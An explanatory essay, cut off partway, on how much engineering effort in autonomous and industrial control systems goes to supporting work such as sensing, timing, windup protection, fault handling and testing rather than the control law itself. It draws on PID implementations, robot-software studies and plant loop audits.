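# How Much of the Work in Building Reliable Autonomous Systems Lies Outside the Control Algorithm

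## What counts as control logic and how its share is measured

An autonomous system is a machine or program that acts toward a goal without a person directing each step. Examples include thermostats, autopilots, driverless cars, and software agents that run on language models. Each contains a control algorithm, or control law, which is a rule that turns measurements and goals into commands. Control theory, the mathematical study of such rules, provides methods for designing them and for proving that the resulting machine will settle rather than oscillate or run out of control.

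Besides a control law, a dependable machine needs calibrated sensors, a program that runs on schedule, a plan for what happens when a part breaks, and testing. This other work is called supporting engineering, and engineers in several fields have reported that it takes up most of a project. *Overview of the Field*, a survey chapter on control, says that the control program is often a small part of a much larger computing system that also performs other management tasks. The size of that part depends on what is counted, and authors count differently.

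### The feedback loop in a car

Cruise control, which Chrysler offered on its 1958 Imperial, is a familiar example of a control system. The driver sets a speed, which is the goal. A sensor measures the car's actual speed. The control law compares the two and computes a throttle command, usually by proportional-integral control. This method, a relative of the PID controllers common in industry, responds to both the present error and the error that has built up over time. An actuator, such as a small motor, then moves the throttle. The engine and the body of the car make up the plant, the physical process under control. The car speeds up or slows down, the sensor takes a new measurement, and the cycle repeats.

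When the car climbs a hill, it slows, the error grows, and the control law opens the throttle further without measuring the slope. Feedback corrects for hills, headwinds and extra passengers without a detailed model of any of them, which is one reason a control law can be short.

Control logic can be short without being trivial. *Overview of the Field* points out that even a thermostat needs some anticipation. Heaters and sensors respond late, so a good thermostat turns the heat off before the room reaches the set temperature. The designer has to understand how the room behaves, but that understanding may end up as a single number in the program.

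In software, the control law is one step among several. *Model Based Synthesis of Control Software from System Level Formal Specifications* (2011) describes the typical program as a loop. On each pass, the program reads sensor measurements digitized by a converter and checks whether the plant is in a condition the control law can handle. If it isn't, the program starts to isolate the fault and recover from it. Otherwise, it computes a command from the law and sends it through another converter to the actuator. A cruise control in *A Self-Healing Hardware Architecture for Safety-Critical Digital Embedded Devices* (2019) also has other logic around its control law, with a proportional-integral controller in the middle of three levels and switching logic above and below it.

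### Supporting engineering and the failures it prevents

Sensing work keeps the control law from acting on false readings, which can occur even when the sensor works perfectly. In *Computer Control*, Wittenmark, Åström and Årzén plot two waves, at 0.1 and 0.9 cycles per second, that give identical values when a computer samples them once a second. A fast vibration can therefore look like a slow drift, an effect called aliasing. Engineers have to filter out the fast signal before sampling, because no later calculation can distinguish the two.

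Actuation work makes the throttle move as far as the command specifies, so that a correct command does not produce the wrong motion.

Timing work keeps each pass of the loop on schedule, because a sound control law can become unstable when it runs too seldom or when the time between passes varies too much (jitter). Wittenmark and colleagues show the effect of slow sampling by converting an analog controller for a disk drive arm into a computer program and running it at two sampling intervals, in units set by the intended speed of response. The arm moves almost as it did under the analog controller at an interval of 0.3, but becomes unstable at 1.4.

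Constraint handling keeps commands and states within limits. For example, a throttle cannot open beyond 100%, and a control law that keeps accumulating error while the throttle is fully open will push the car well past its set speed.

Fault handling stops one bad reading or broken part from causing an accident, and it can take only a few lines of code. Chur, Johnsen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Control Equations*, examined 184 controllers in open-source robot software. One returns a command of zero whenever the error is not a valid number. Another stops the robot if its latest speed command is too old; without this check, a robot that lost its radio link would keep driving at the last speed it received. Machines with duplicate sensors or computers also need redundancy management, which compares the duplicates, chooses which to trust and removes failed ones, so that a single faulty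 unit cannot control the machine.

Safety functions prevent actions that would be dangerous even when every part works. Many are interlocks, logic that blocks an action unless stated safety conditions hold. In a car, a safety function disconnects the cruise control when the driver touches the brake, so that the engine does not pull against the brakes.

Operator modes let a person turn the controller off, take over by hand or change its settings. Careful design prevents the jolt that can occur during switching if the old and new commands differ.

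Verification and validation catch mistakes in all of the above. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that the specification describes the right system. Chur and colleagues found little of either in the robot projects. Some tests checked whether parameters loaded correctly and whether the robot stopped on outdated input, but the researchers found none that checked how a controller's output behaved over time.

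### Four yardsticks

The control-law share is the fraction of a project that goes to the control law. It equals C / (C + S), where C is the amount that goes to the control law and S is the amount that goes to supporting engineering. Both amounts must be in the same unit, and at least four units are possible.

Lines of code are the easiest measure to obtain, since anyone with access to the program can count them. Engineer hours include work that never becomes code, such as modeling the plant, tuning the control law on the real machine or tracing a loose wire. Cost includes labor and purchases such as sensors, spare computers, test tracks and certification fees. The last measure is the fraction of recorded defects or failures that investigators trace to the control law.

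An example with invented figures shows how far the first two can diverge. Suppose a small team builds a warehouse cart that drives at a set speed. Its state estimator combines wheel and motion-sensor readings into a best guess of how the cart is moving, and its limit checks keep the motor command within range.

| Part of the cart project | Lines of code | Engineer hours |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rule from estimated speed to motor command | 100 | 80 |
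| State estimator | 300 | 170 |
| Limit checks | 100 | 50 |
| Sensor and motor drivers, copied from a supplier | 900 | 50 |
| Fault handling and interlocks | 150 | 200 |
| Operator modes and display | 250 | 100 |
| Testing | 200 | 200 |
| Wiring, mounting and calibration | 0 | 150 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,000 |

The copied drivers account for 45% of the lines but 5% of the hours. Fault handling and interlocks make up under 8% of the lines but take a fifth of the hours, because the team has to provoke each failure to check the response. On a machine that needs certification, a safety function of that length could take months to test. Wiring and calibration take 150 hours and produce no code.

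Engineers often generate control code automatically from a design, which can also distort a line count. According to *Control software analysis, Part I Open-loop properties* (2008), the generated code often contains detailed computations that appear nowhere in the control law, so a count could credit the law with many lines that nobody wrote. The same paper argues that engineers must examine the generated code by a process independent of the one that produced it, which means generating code saves only some of the labor.

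Some work also leaves little or no trace in code. Chur and colleagues could not tell whether a project had tested its robot in the real world unless the test left something in the repository. They note that developers consider sensor update rates and communication delays when choosing a controller, but the program seldom reflects this explicitly. They also left out projects that contained only hardware drivers, which was sensible for a study of controllers, but means that a line count on the same sample would miss a good deal of supporting engineering.

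Defect counts show where failures originate, while the other three measures track effort. A control law may cause few failures because a team spent years on it. Defects are also hard to assign to either the control law or the software. Engineers usually design the law first and write the software afterward, as *On Model Based Synthesis of Embedded Control Software* (2012) describes, so they learn only late how long each pass of the loop takes. If the worst-case time exceeds the sampling interval, they may have to rewrite the software or simplify the law. One investigator could reasonably record this as a timing defect and another as a defect in the control law.

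### Where the control law ends

The control law's share of the cart project also depends on whether the state estimator and the limit checks count as part of the law, and a better measure does not solve this problem. If both count, the law has 500 of the 2,000 lines of code (25%) and 300 of the 1,000 hours of work (30%). If neither counts, it has 100 lines (5%) and 80 hours (8%).

The total is also open to dispute. An engineer might reasonably leave out the 900 copied lines because the team did not write them. The total then drops to 1,100 lines, and the share becomes 45% with the wide definition of the law or 9% with the narrow one. The same small program can therefore yield four different shares between 5% and 45%, and a reader who saw only the percentage could not tell which definitions produced it.

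Engineers draw the line between control logic and other code in different places. Control textbooks often treat the state estimator as part of the controller, but one project in the sample of Chur and colleagues keeps its Kalman filter, a standard state estimator, in a separate file from the control law. Other projects put actuator limits in the same file as the control calculation. Similarly, in a sample program by Wittenmark and colleagues, the routine that computes the command also keeps it within the upper and lower limits.

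The narrow definition cannot be applied to some control laws. Model predictive control uses a model of the plant to predict the effects of possible commands, then chooses among them by solving an optimization problem. The limits are part of that problem, so removing them would change it. With a simpler law, an engineer typically adds limit checks around the calculation, where they can be counted separately. Two carts with identical limits could therefore have quite different control-law shares because of their designs, even if the same counting method were used for both.

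Work can also move from supporting engineering into the control law. In the disk-drive example, using a faster computer would fix the instability at the long sampling interval and would count as supporting engineering. Wittenmark and colleagues instead redesign the control law for that interval, keeping the controller's structure but choosing new coefficients, and the arm reaches its target in two samples. Their remedy counts as control-law work, although it fixes the same fault.

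The term "control logic" is also ambiguous. "Core control logic" sometimes means the control law, but *What Is Control Logic?*, a page from MathWorks, which makes the engineering software Simulink, uses "control logic" for the part of a controller that switches modes, schedules tasks and handles faults. Most of that is supporting engineering in the sense used above. A statement that control logic dominates a program could therefore mean that the control law is nearly all of the program or hardly any of it. Looking only at systems with one kind of logic would not avoid the problem, because most practical systems combine continuous control with discrete switching, according to the article on hybrid control in the encyclopedia EOLSS.

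Professional training probably affects what people count as control logic. *Overview of the Field* remarks that a software engineer sees an F-16 fighter as one more peripheral attached to a computer, while a control engineer sees the computer as merely one way to implement the feedback law. The chapter considers neither view adequate, but each would lead to a different idea of which work is central and which is support.

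The narrow definition of the control law is more useful for comparing projects. It includes only the rule that turns measurements and goals into commands, and excludes estimators and limit checks wherever a source allows them to be separated. Because this definition makes small shares more likely, a small share is weaker evidence than it looks.

Three things could explain a report that the control law was only a small part of a project. The small share may reflect a fact about dependable systems, since sensors fail, valves stick and operators make mistakes however good the law is, and somebody has to prepare for all of it. It may instead result from how engineers design such systems, in which case a law that accounts for limits and faults from the start would have a larger share. Or it may come from how the work was counted, as with the cart. All three explanations can hold at once, but they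 affect whether an old share is useful for planning a new system, such as a language-model agent and its harness, the software that connects the model to tools, memory, permissions and users. A share that reflects a lasting fact about dependability might apply to the agent. One that depends on a design would apply only if the agent's builders divided the work the same way, and one that came from the counting would not help them estimate how much work to expect.

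## What an industrial controller adds to the PID equation

PID is one of the shortest and most common control laws, so it is a convenient case for seeing what else a working controller contains. Sundström, Hägglund and colleagues report in *Reference Implementation of the PID Controller* (2024) that billions of digital PID controllers are running, in equipment from laptop fans to nuclear power plants. They published their own code because most existing versions are proprietary, undocumented or both. They also say that many commercial versions lack features that practical problems require.

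### From compressed air to software

The first PID controllers ran on compressed air and had no code. One bellows pushed on a pivoting beam with a force set by the desired value, and another pushed back with a force set by the measurement. Any imbalance changed the air pressure going to a valve. *Process Control*, a set of lecture slides by Åström, dates the Fulscope, a PID controller from Taylor Instruments, to 1939. John Ziegler, who worked on it, called it the first unit to combine all three PID actions.

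According to the slides, instruments rose from 0.4% of the cost of a factory in 1920 to 1.4% in 1935, and controllers apparently made up a third of instrument spending in 1923. Each controller was a complete device with its own valves and bellows, so the control law's share of that spending would have been smaller.

Compressed air was also safe around flammable vapor. Bennett (2002), in *Control and the Digital Computer*, reports that process companies doubted the reliability of vacuum tubes and worried about fire in petrochemical plants. They therefore first used computers to record data and supervise other controllers. In March 1959, a computer with 103 measurements and 14 outputs began operating on a polymerization unit at Texaco's plant in Port Arthur, Texas. Five outputs controlled valves directly, and the other nine adjusted the setpoints, or target values, of analog controllers, which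 still ran the loops.

Direct digital control, in which the computer replaces the analog controllers, followed in 1962. Monsanto began a three-month trial in Texas in March. In November, Imperial Chemical Industries started up a system at its soda ash plant in Fleetwood, England, with 224 measurements and 98 control loops. A simple loop needs only one measurement, so more than half of the measurements presumably served other purposes, such as monitoring. The Science Museum Group's catalog entry *Argus 200 process control computer* repeats the claim that Fleetwood was the first such system, but Bennett says Monsanto's trial was first.

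The change from pneumatic controllers to computers also removed some built-in protections. The textbook chapter *Implementation* describes a pneumatic PID controller in which the bellows that stores the integral fills slowly from the controller's own output pressure. That pressure cannot exceed the supply pressure, so neither can the stored integral. In a computer, the integral has no such limit unless a programmer adds one. According to the chapter, people took quite a while to appreciate measurement filtering and protection of the integral in computer versions, partly because nobody had documented the details well.

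### The equation and its three terms

The textbook equation is:

```
u(t) = K * [ e(t) + (1/Ti) * ∫ e dt + Td * de/dt ]
```

Here u is the command to the actuator and e is the error, the setpoint minus the measurement. The engineer chooses the gain K, the integral time Ti and the derivative time Td.

The proportional term, K times e, responds to the present error, but on its own it usually leaves some error uncorrected. Suppose a heater must run at 40% to keep a tank at the right temperature, and K is 2% per degree. A purely proportional controller commands 40% only while the tank is 20 degrees too cold.

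The integral term adds up past errors and keeps changing until the error is zero, which closes the gap. Under a constant error, it grows by the size of the proportional term every Ti seconds. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing, so it reduces the heat before the tank reaches the setpoint. Td is how many seconds ahead the controller extrapolates the current trend.

A computer works in steps, so a program replaces the integral with a running sum and the derivative with a difference between successive errors. If it runs every h seconds, the whole law takes five lines:

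```
e = setpoint - measurement
I = I + K * h / Ti * e
D = K * Td * (e - e_old) / h
u = K * e + I + D
e_old = e
```

Industrial users choose among several versions of this law. *Industrial Applications of PID Control* (McMillan, 2012) lists eight common ones, which differ in the terms they include and in how those terms respond to a new setpoint. When an operator raises the setpoint, the error jumps, and the derivative line above turns the jump into a spike at the valve. Sundström and colleagues avoid the spike by taking the derivative of the measurement alone.

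Choosing K, Ti and Td, which engineers call tuning, adds no lines of code. Ziegler recalled that when he adjusted a new controller on a still in a chemical plant, "it was almost a life's work getting the settings." In 1942 he and a colleague, Nichols, published rules for calculating the settings from a short experiment.

### Measurement filtering

The first problem with running the five-line program on a real plant is noise, which the derivative term magnifies. If a temperature reading flickers by 0.1 degrees between samples taken 0.1 seconds apart, the program computes a slope of 1 degree per second. With a gain of 1% per degree and a derivative time of 5 seconds, the command jumps by 5% even though the actual temperature has not changed.

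An electronic filter ahead of the computer removes the fast vibrations that cause aliasing, and a software filter then smooths the sampled values. *Implementation* works out a typical design for the electronic filter, which reduces signals at half the sampling frequency by a factor of 16. If the computer samples ten times a second, this filter has to begin cutting at about 1.25 cycles per second. Sundström and colleagues give the software filter a default time constant of ten sampling intervals.

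Smoothing delays the measurement. With that default, a slow change in the plant reaches the control law about 20 intervals after it happens. McMillan gives a formula for the effect of delay when something disturbs the plant without warning, such as a sudden inflow of cold water. If θ is the total delay around the loop and τ is the time constant of the plant, then even with the best tuning, the peak error will be about θ / (θ + τ) of the error that the disturbance would cause with no control. For a time constant of 100 seconds and a delay of 10 seconds, that is 9%. Doubling the delay raises it to 17% and almost quadruples the accumulated error.

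Valves, sensor housings, pipes and filters all add to the delay θ, so a plant with a slow sensor can perform poorly even with a good control law. McMillan notes that a loop with little delay performs as badly as a slow one if its tuning is sluggish, and the money spent on faster equipment is then wasted.

### Output limits and windup

The program needs a line that keeps the valve command between 0 and 100%:

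```
u = max(min(u, 100), 0)
```

As with the cruise control at full throttle, the integral keeps growing while the output sits at its limit. Engineers call this windup.

Suppose a PI controller, which has no derivative term, has a gain of 1 and an integral time of 10 seconds. The integral starts at 0. A tank is 20 units too cold for 60 seconds, so the error is +20 and the integral rises by 2 every second. After 40 seconds the integral is 80 and the proportional term is 20, which puts the output at 100%. The heater is then at full power, but the integral keeps rising for another 20 seconds and reaches 120.

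The tank then becomes 5 units too warm, and the error changes to -5. The heater should back off, but the proportional term is now -5 and the integral is 120. They add up to 115, so the output stays at 100%. The integral falls by 0.5 every second, so the heater runs at full power for another 30 seconds, until the integral reaches 105 and the output begins to drop.

The simplest protection stops the integration when the output reaches its limit. The integral then holds at 80, and when the error changes to -5 the output drops at once to 75. *Implementation* uses another method, tracking, which continuously pulls the integral back by an amount that depends on how far the computed output exceeds the limit. Tracking has a time constant of its own, and the result depends on it:

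| Protection | Integral after 60 s | Output when the error becomes -5 | Further time at the limit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 120 | 100% | 30 s |
| Integration stops at the limit | 80 | 75% | 0 s |
| Tracking, time constant 1 s | 82 | 77% | 0 s |
| Tracking, time constant 10 s | 97 | 92% | 0 s |

The last row also describes the old pneumatic arrangement, in which the output fed the integral. Sundström and colleagues consider both methods satisfactory in practice, but chose to stop integrating at the limit because tracking adds another parameter to tune.

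Either method works only if the program can detect that the actuator has reached its limit. *Implementation* describes commercial systems that put the protection inside the PID block and let engineers add other signals to the command afterward. The sum can then exceed the limit while the PID block's output stays within range, so the integral winds up despite the protection. A large, slow valve causes a similar problem. McMillan recommends feeding the valve's actual position back into the integral calculation, which keeps the command from running ahead of the valve but requires a position sensor and wiring.

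### Manual mode and bumpless transfer

Almost every industrial controller has a manual mode, in which the operator sets the output directly. The code for this mode is short, since the program only has to send the operator's value in place of its own, but switching back to automatic control is harder to handle.

Suppose an operator has held a valve at 60% by hand while the control law, running in the background, has computed an output of 35%. Switching to automatic would make the valve jump by 25 percentage points. Bumpless transfer prevents this by resetting the integral at the moment of switching so the three terms add up to 60%. The controller then moves the valve gradually from there.

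Changing a setting can cause the same jump, depending on how the program stores the integral. A program may store the plain sum of errors and multiply it by K/Ti only when it needs the result. With a sum of 500, a gain of 1 and an integral time of 10 seconds, the integral term is 50%. Changing the integral time to 20 seconds immediately cuts that term to 25%. The five-line program avoids the jump because it multiplies each error by K/Ti before adding it to the sum. Both programs implement the same equation, so a proof about the equation would not show which one jumps.

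Sundström and colleagues handle windup and bumpless transfer together by writing the law in incremental form. On each pass, the program calculates how much each term has changed and adds the changes to the previous command:

```
u = u_old + change in P + change in I + change in D
```

In this form of the law, the previous command stores the integral. If the program limits u before saving it, the stored value cannot exceed the limit, and in the tank example the output again drops to 75%. If the operator has set the valve to 60%, the next automatic command starts from 60%. This form therefore replaces two pieces of supporting code. However, a controller without an integral term cannot hold a steady output in this form, so Sundström and colleagues need several extra lines for that case.

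### Alarms and sensor checks

The published code has no alarms or sensor checks, which a plant also needs. An alarm can simply compare the measurement with one threshold for triggering and another for clearing, so that a reading hovering near a threshold does not set it off repeatedly.

Sensor checks catch false readings before the control law acts on them. Many industrial sensors report their value as an electric current between 4 and 20 milliamps. According to *Implementation*, the range starts at 4 mainly because the same two wires also power the sensor. As a side effect, a current of zero points to a broken wire or a dead sensor, and a program can test for it in one line of code.

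A sensor that freezes at a believable value is harder to detect. McMillan notes that the integral keeps driving the output while a failed measurement stays the same. With the settings from the tank example, a reading stuck 5 units below the setpoint raises the output by 0.5% every second, which takes a valve from half open to fully open in 100 seconds. Windup protection does nothing until the valve reaches its limit. The program has to detect that the reading has stopped changing, but good control also produces a steady reading.

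After detecting a fault, the controller might hold its last output, close the valve or hand over to the operator. The right choice depends on whether the valve carries fuel or cooling water, information the PID equation does not include. Deciding what the alarm and shutdown logic should do takes longer than programming it. Wittenmark and colleagues write that such logic is easy to include in a computer, which is surely true of the programming.

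### Counting the lines

*Building PID Controls in Software*, a guide from the data-acquisition equipment maker Microstar Laboratories, presents a bare PID law in eight lines by its own count, or about 20 with common additions. Neither count includes variable declarations. Sundström and colleagues give no total, but their five listings have 123 numbered lines, or 87 without blank and comment-only lines. The 87 lines include declarations, function headers and the lines that close each block. Counted the same way, the sample program in *Implementation* has 14 lines.

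| Program | Lines | Contents |
|---|---:|---|
| Microstar Laboratories, bare | 8 | Three terms |
| *Implementation*, first sample program | 14 | Three terms, derivative filter, output limits, windup protection, bumpless changes of settings |
| Microstar Laboratories, with additions | About 20 | Three terms and a few common additions, such as limits and windup protection |
| Sundström and colleagues, main function | 36 | Three terms, output limits, manual mode, tracking of an outside signal, bumpless transfer |
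| Sundström and colleagues, all listings | 87 | The above, measurement filter, external windup protection, correction for uneven timing, a loop that runs the controller |

Eight of the 87 lines implement the bare PID law. Three compute the changes in the terms, two add them to the previous command, and three store values for the next pass. The law therefore makes up about 9% of all the listings and 22% of the main function. In Microstar's longer version, it makes up about 40%. All three figures are for the same law under the narrow definition, and they differ mainly because of how much each program includes.

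Programming style also affects the control law's share of the code. *Implementation* combines calculations to fit several plant functions into 14 lines, which makes the law hard to separate from the code that supports it. The 87 lines are also incomplete. They call functions that read the sensor and move the actuator, but Sundström and colleagues leave those functions to the user, along with the code that keeps two tasks from changing the same variable at once. In a finished controller, the law's share would be below 9%.

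Verbruggen and Åström (1989) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Feedback Control* that algorithms are "only a minor part of the code" in a practical control system. Apart from the operator interface, they said, most of the code is logic for switching modes, preventing bumps and windup, and supervising automatic tuning, and this logic takes significant effort to implement and debug. Åström, Anton and Årzén (1986) had likewise found "a substantial amount of heuristic logic" in control engineering in *Expert Control*.

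Neither paper counted how much of this logic there was. Their authors had a reason to emphasize the amount, because both papers proposed giving the logic to an expert system, a program that applies written rules. Much of the evidence also comes from one department at Lund University, where Åström, Wittenmark and Sundström all worked. Microstar Laboratories, which is outside that group, agrees, saying that the real challenge is getting data into and out of the calculation on time, but it sells equipment for doing so.

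A more capable control law does not necessarily reduce the surrounding work. In *Travels in Process Reality*, Åström fits a self-tuning regulator into 35 lines of FORTRAN. The regulator estimates how the plant behaves and adjusts its control law to match. Verbruggen and Åström write that an adaptive controller of this general kind also needs, among other things, a stability monitor, checks on the data used for the estimates, tests of each new design, and an ordinary PID controller as a backup.

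### How sampling and jitter undermine a proof

Many stability proofs in control theory assume that the command responds to the measurement at every instant. A computer instead holds each command until the next pass, which delays the response by half a sampling interval on average, even if the calculation takes no time. The controller in *Implementation* keeps the delay near that minimum by doing only three additions and two multiplications between reading the sensor and sending the command. It does the remaining calculations afterward. According to *Implementation*, most commercial systems are built with less care, and their delays are often several sampling intervals.

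Too much delay makes a correction arrive after the error has changed direction, so the correction adds to the error. The disk-drive controller of Wittenmark and colleagues worked at a sampling interval of 0.3 time units but became unstable at 1.4. Their equations give the analog version a phase margin of 37 degrees, or 0.64 radians, at a frequency of 1 radian per time unit, so the loop can tolerate an extra delay of about 0.64 time units. Sampling adds a delay of about half the interval. That is about 0.15 units at the shorter interval and about 0.7 at the longer one, which exceeds the limit.

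Translating the control law into code introduces another error. Wittenmark and colleagues replace a derivative in the control law with a simple difference, and with their settings each pass multiplies the controller's stored value by 1 - 2h, where h is the sampling interval. At an interval of 0.3 the factor is 0.4, and old values fade as they should. At 1.4 it is -1.8, so old values grow and change sign on every pass. Other approximations avoid this. *Implementation* compares four approximations of the derivative term and finds little difference between them when sampling is fast, but one becomes unstable if the interval exceeds twice the time constant of the derivative filter.

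An engineer can design the control law for a particular sampling interval and prove that the sampled loop is stable, but the proof usually assumes that the interval never changes. Jitter, which is variation in the interval, breaks that assumption. Suppose a program expects 0.1 seconds between passes, but another task on the computer delays it so that 0.2 seconds pass. A temperature rising by 1 degree per second has then risen by 0.2 degrees. The program divides by 0.1 and computes a slope of 2 degrees per second, twice the true value. It also adds half as much to the integral as it should.

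Wireless sensors produce a more extreme version of this problem because they report infrequently to save their batteries. If a sensor reports every 8 seconds and the controller runs every half second, the derivative calculation divides 8 seconds of change by half a second and overstates the slope by a factor of 16. McMillan describes a modified PID controller that waits for a new reading before it updates the integral and derivative, then uses the actual time since the previous reading.

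Sundström and colleagues also measure the time between passes and rescale their calculation to match. This is useful in their example loop, where every pass exceeds the planned interval by the time the PID function takes, because the loop works out how long to sleep from a clock reading taken before the function runs. Rescaling corrects the arithmetic for such differences, but it cannot undo the effects of a long delay, during which the plant receives no new command.

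A loop can still work when its proof no longer applies. If the computer samples much faster than the plant responds, the remaining margin usually covers the delay and some jitter. Someone still has to check this on the actual computer with its other tasks running.

### Timing and testing in 141 robot projects

The February 2026 study by Chur and colleagues shows how often programmers leave out such checks. They searched the code-sharing site GitHub for projects built on ROS, a widely used software framework for robots. From 450 search results, they kept 141 repositories containing 184 controllers (the paper's introduction gives 186). PID was the most common control law, with 55 controllers, followed by model predictive control with 21.

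The conversion from continuous equations to code was mostly ad hoc. PID programs typically timed each pass with a local clock and approximated the derivative with a simple difference. The researchers found no filtering of the derivative and no other protection against uneven timing. Many projects relied on ROS to run the controller on time and did not check whether it had.

Time limits matter even more for model predictive control, because a hard optimization problem may take longer to solve than the time available. Only one controller had an explicit limit on its solver's run time, while the others relied on the solver finishing in time.

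The researchers found evidence of testing in 90 of the 141 repositories (64%), counting even a configuration file for a simulator. Simulation appeared in 78 repositories, tests of individual pieces of code in 18, and tests of how pieces work together in 7, with some overlap. Most projects seem to have used simulation to watch the robot move. Only one supplied fixed test paths, and it had no automatic way to decide whether the robot had followed them well enough.

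These results are weak evidence about factories. The sample leaves out industrial code, which its owners seldom publish, and the study excluded functions that depend on hardware limits, including windup protection. One author did most of the analysis by hand. Developers of the other 51 projects may have run tests without leaving a record. The study also did not measure how well the controllers performed on real machines, as audits of working control loops in process plants have done.

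The study also measures code quality, not effort, so it cannot provide a control-law share. It does suggest that such shares should be read with caution, because a robot project that skips filtering, timing checks and tests will have a larger control-law share than a finished industrial controller.

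## Where the time went in factories and process plants, 1990 to 2005

A code listing shows a controller only as it was when finished, but refineries, chemical plants and paper mills run it for years while valves wear, raw materials change and operators adjust settings. In the early 1990s, consultants began to publish audits of working control loops that recorded how many performed badly and why. These audits come closest to the defect yardstick. Evidence on lines of code and working hours is scarcer, and the most detailed study comes from a company that built machining lines.

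### Audits of working loops

David Ender, president of the control firm Techmation, wrote in 1993 that more than 30% of the PID controllers at a typical plant ran in manual mode. Ender also judged 65% of controllers to be poorly tuned, or deliberately detuned to hide another fault. Nash (2020) reports in *Aggregated PID data provides process manufacturers with new insights* that Ender drew on projects at hundreds of plants, but calls the findings anecdotal because nobody yet had software for checking control loops in bulk. Ender's evidence on valves was thinner, coming from 31 valves in a single system, 11 of which had too much friction.

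Bialkowski, another consultant, reached a similar conclusion in the same year. His Toronto firm, EnTech Control, studied pulp and paper mills, and Pulp and Paper Canada reports that nearly 80% of the control loops there made the process vary more.

A sticking valve can make a loop do that. Suppose a flow is correct when its valve is 50% open, but friction lets the valve move only in jumps, from 49.5% to 50.5% and back. At 49.5% the flow is slightly low, so the controller's integral term grows until the valve jumps. At 50.5% the flow is slightly high, so the integral term shrinks until the valve jumps back. The loop oscillates for as long as it stays in automatic, and retuning changes how often the valve jumps but doesn't fix the sticking.

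EnTech put inadequate valve maintenance at 30% of the causes and poor tuning at another 30%. Pulp and Paper Canada adds the two and says that more than half of the causes directly involve valves, which is true only if poor tuning counts as a valve problem. Chemical Processing's *Optimization Needs More Than Technology* (2003) repeats the 80% figure without saying how many loops EnTech examined. Emerson, which sells valves and control systems, attributes 30% to valves, 30% to tuning and 20% to process design, based on its own site audits. These figures are so close to EnTech's that both sets may come from the same audits, in which case they should count only once.

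*Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring*, by Desborough and Miller of Honeywell, used a much larger sample and stated its method. Honeywell collected data on 26,000 PID controllers over about two years, ending around 2000. A program compared each loop's variation with the smallest variation that any feedback controller could achieve given the loop's delay, checked for oscillation, and then assigned a grade.

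| Grade | Share of 26,000 controllers |
|---|---:|
| Excellent | 16% |
| Acceptable | 16% |
| Fair | 22% |
| Poor | 10% |
| Open loop | 36% |

"Open loop" means that the controller spent more than 30% of the recorded time in manual or with its output stuck at a limit. Some of these controllers were working as intended, such as one for a bypass valve that operators need only at startup. Half of the controllers that were not open loop were acceptable or excellent. The better-known figure, that only a third of industrial controllers perform acceptably, includes every open-loop controller as a failure.

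The grades have other weaknesses. A controller on a surge tank should let the level drift, because the tank is there to absorb changes in flow. The program graded every level controller as if it had this purpose, but Desborough and Miller say that only about two thirds do, and they admit that level loops received a disproportionate number of the wrong grades. Honeywell also sold a loop-monitoring service, so it stood to gain from finding faults.

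Valves accounted for about a third of the fair and poor controllers, close to EnTech's 30%, and about 11% of the whole sample. However, how often an auditor blames the valve depends on the test. At a refinery in Durban, South Africa, technicians tested the valves on seven troublesome loops by moving them and measuring the friction and slack. All seven failed a common standard that allows 1%, but only three needed work when engineers fixed the loops. Four loops needed only tuning, two needed only valve work and one needed both.

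Some faults were caused by people doing their own jobs properly. Desborough and Miller describe a plant where an environmental team went from valve to valve with a gas probe and tightened the packing around any stem that leaked. Tight packing makes a valve stick. Weeks later, operators complained of sluggish loops, and the control engineer sent a technician to loosen the packing again.

Tuning counts as control-law work, so the law accounts for about 30% of the causes in the EnTech and Emerson figures. That is over three times its 9% share of the lines in the code that Sundström and colleagues published. The equation itself was seldom the problem. In a Honeywell survey of 11,600 controllers at 18 sites, the average site used PID for about 97% of its controllers. PID came ready-made in every control system, whereas another algorithm could take up to 100 times as much effort to implement.

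Auditors and plant staff disagreed about how much tuning could fix. When Honeywell interviewed more than 20 managers, engineers and technicians at eight sites in 1998, it heard that tuning resolved only a small proportion of problems. Beall's handbook chapter, *Process Impact*, likewise finds that up to 75% of the loops in its case studies needed work on instruments or valves, usually before better tuning could help. Faults can hide one another, so giving a percentage for each cause makes the causes look more separate than they were.

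None of these audits recorded how long repairs took, but the number of controllers per engineer limits the average time each could have received. Desborough and Miller estimate that about 10,000 engineers looked after three million controllers, or 300 each. If an engineer worked 2,000 hours a year and did nothing else, each controller would get less than seven hours a year. These engineers also maintained alarms, built operator displays, attended meetings and supported more advanced controllers.

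A breakdown from ABB, which makes control systems, shows that little of the cost of a control loop could go to the control law. It divides the cost among the sensor, the valve, installation, engineering, commissioning, maintenance and a share of the control computer, and the largest of these is 26% of the total. Choosing and tuning the law would fall mostly under engineering and commissioning, which also include much other work.

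### Later surveys

Nash compiled data from 116 plants and found much better results than Ender had:

| Condition | Ender, 1993 | Nash, 2020 |
|---|---:|---:|
| In manual or outside the designated mode | Over 30% | 14% most of the time, 5% occasionally |
| In need of tuning | 65% | 20%, with another 25% "fair" |
| Excessive valve friction | 11 of 31 valves | 5% of loops |

Loops have probably improved, since modern equipment diagnoses more of its own faults, but the comparison exaggerates the gain. Nash heads Control Station, which sells loop-monitoring software, and the 116 plants were its customers. Plants that pay to monitor their loops probably maintain them better than most. Nash also counts time outside a controller's "normal" mode, so a loop its designers meant to leave in manual counts as healthy, whereas Honeywell's program would have graded it open loop.

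Hägglund (2026), in *Lessons Learned during 50 Years in Control*, cites a paper-mill audit in which about 30% of all loops had sticking or slack valves. The difference from Nash's 5% may be due to the industry as well as the definition, since Nash counts only friction above 2% and excludes slack.

Valve faults can also make a self-tuning controller adapt wrongly. A sticking valve makes the loop oscillate, and the controller can adjust its settings as if the plant itself caused the oscillation. When Hägglund and others developed an adaptive PID controller, they had to write supporting code to protect the control law from this fault. The code includes a detector that adds up the error between zero crossings and stops the adaptation when large values come too often.

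Even well-tuned loops deteriorate. *Beyond Retuning* (2026), a paper for a pulp and paper conference, attributes this to mechanical wear, changed operating conditions, altered filters and operators' interventions. It proposes a monthly review of the worst loops. Large companies now automate some of this work. BASF monitors more than 30,000 loops at its Ludwigshafen site, according to the IEEE Control Systems Society (2019).

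### Model predictive control

A single PID loop handles one measurement and one actuator. Model predictive control (MPC) can coordinate dozens of each, using a model of how every input affects every measurement to plan minutes or hours ahead. On each pass, a typical MPC program solves a problem like this:

```
choose the next M commands u to minimize
    sum of (setpoint - predicted y)^2 + w * sum of (change in u)^2
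subject to
    u_min <= u <= u_max
    change in u within the actuator's speed limit
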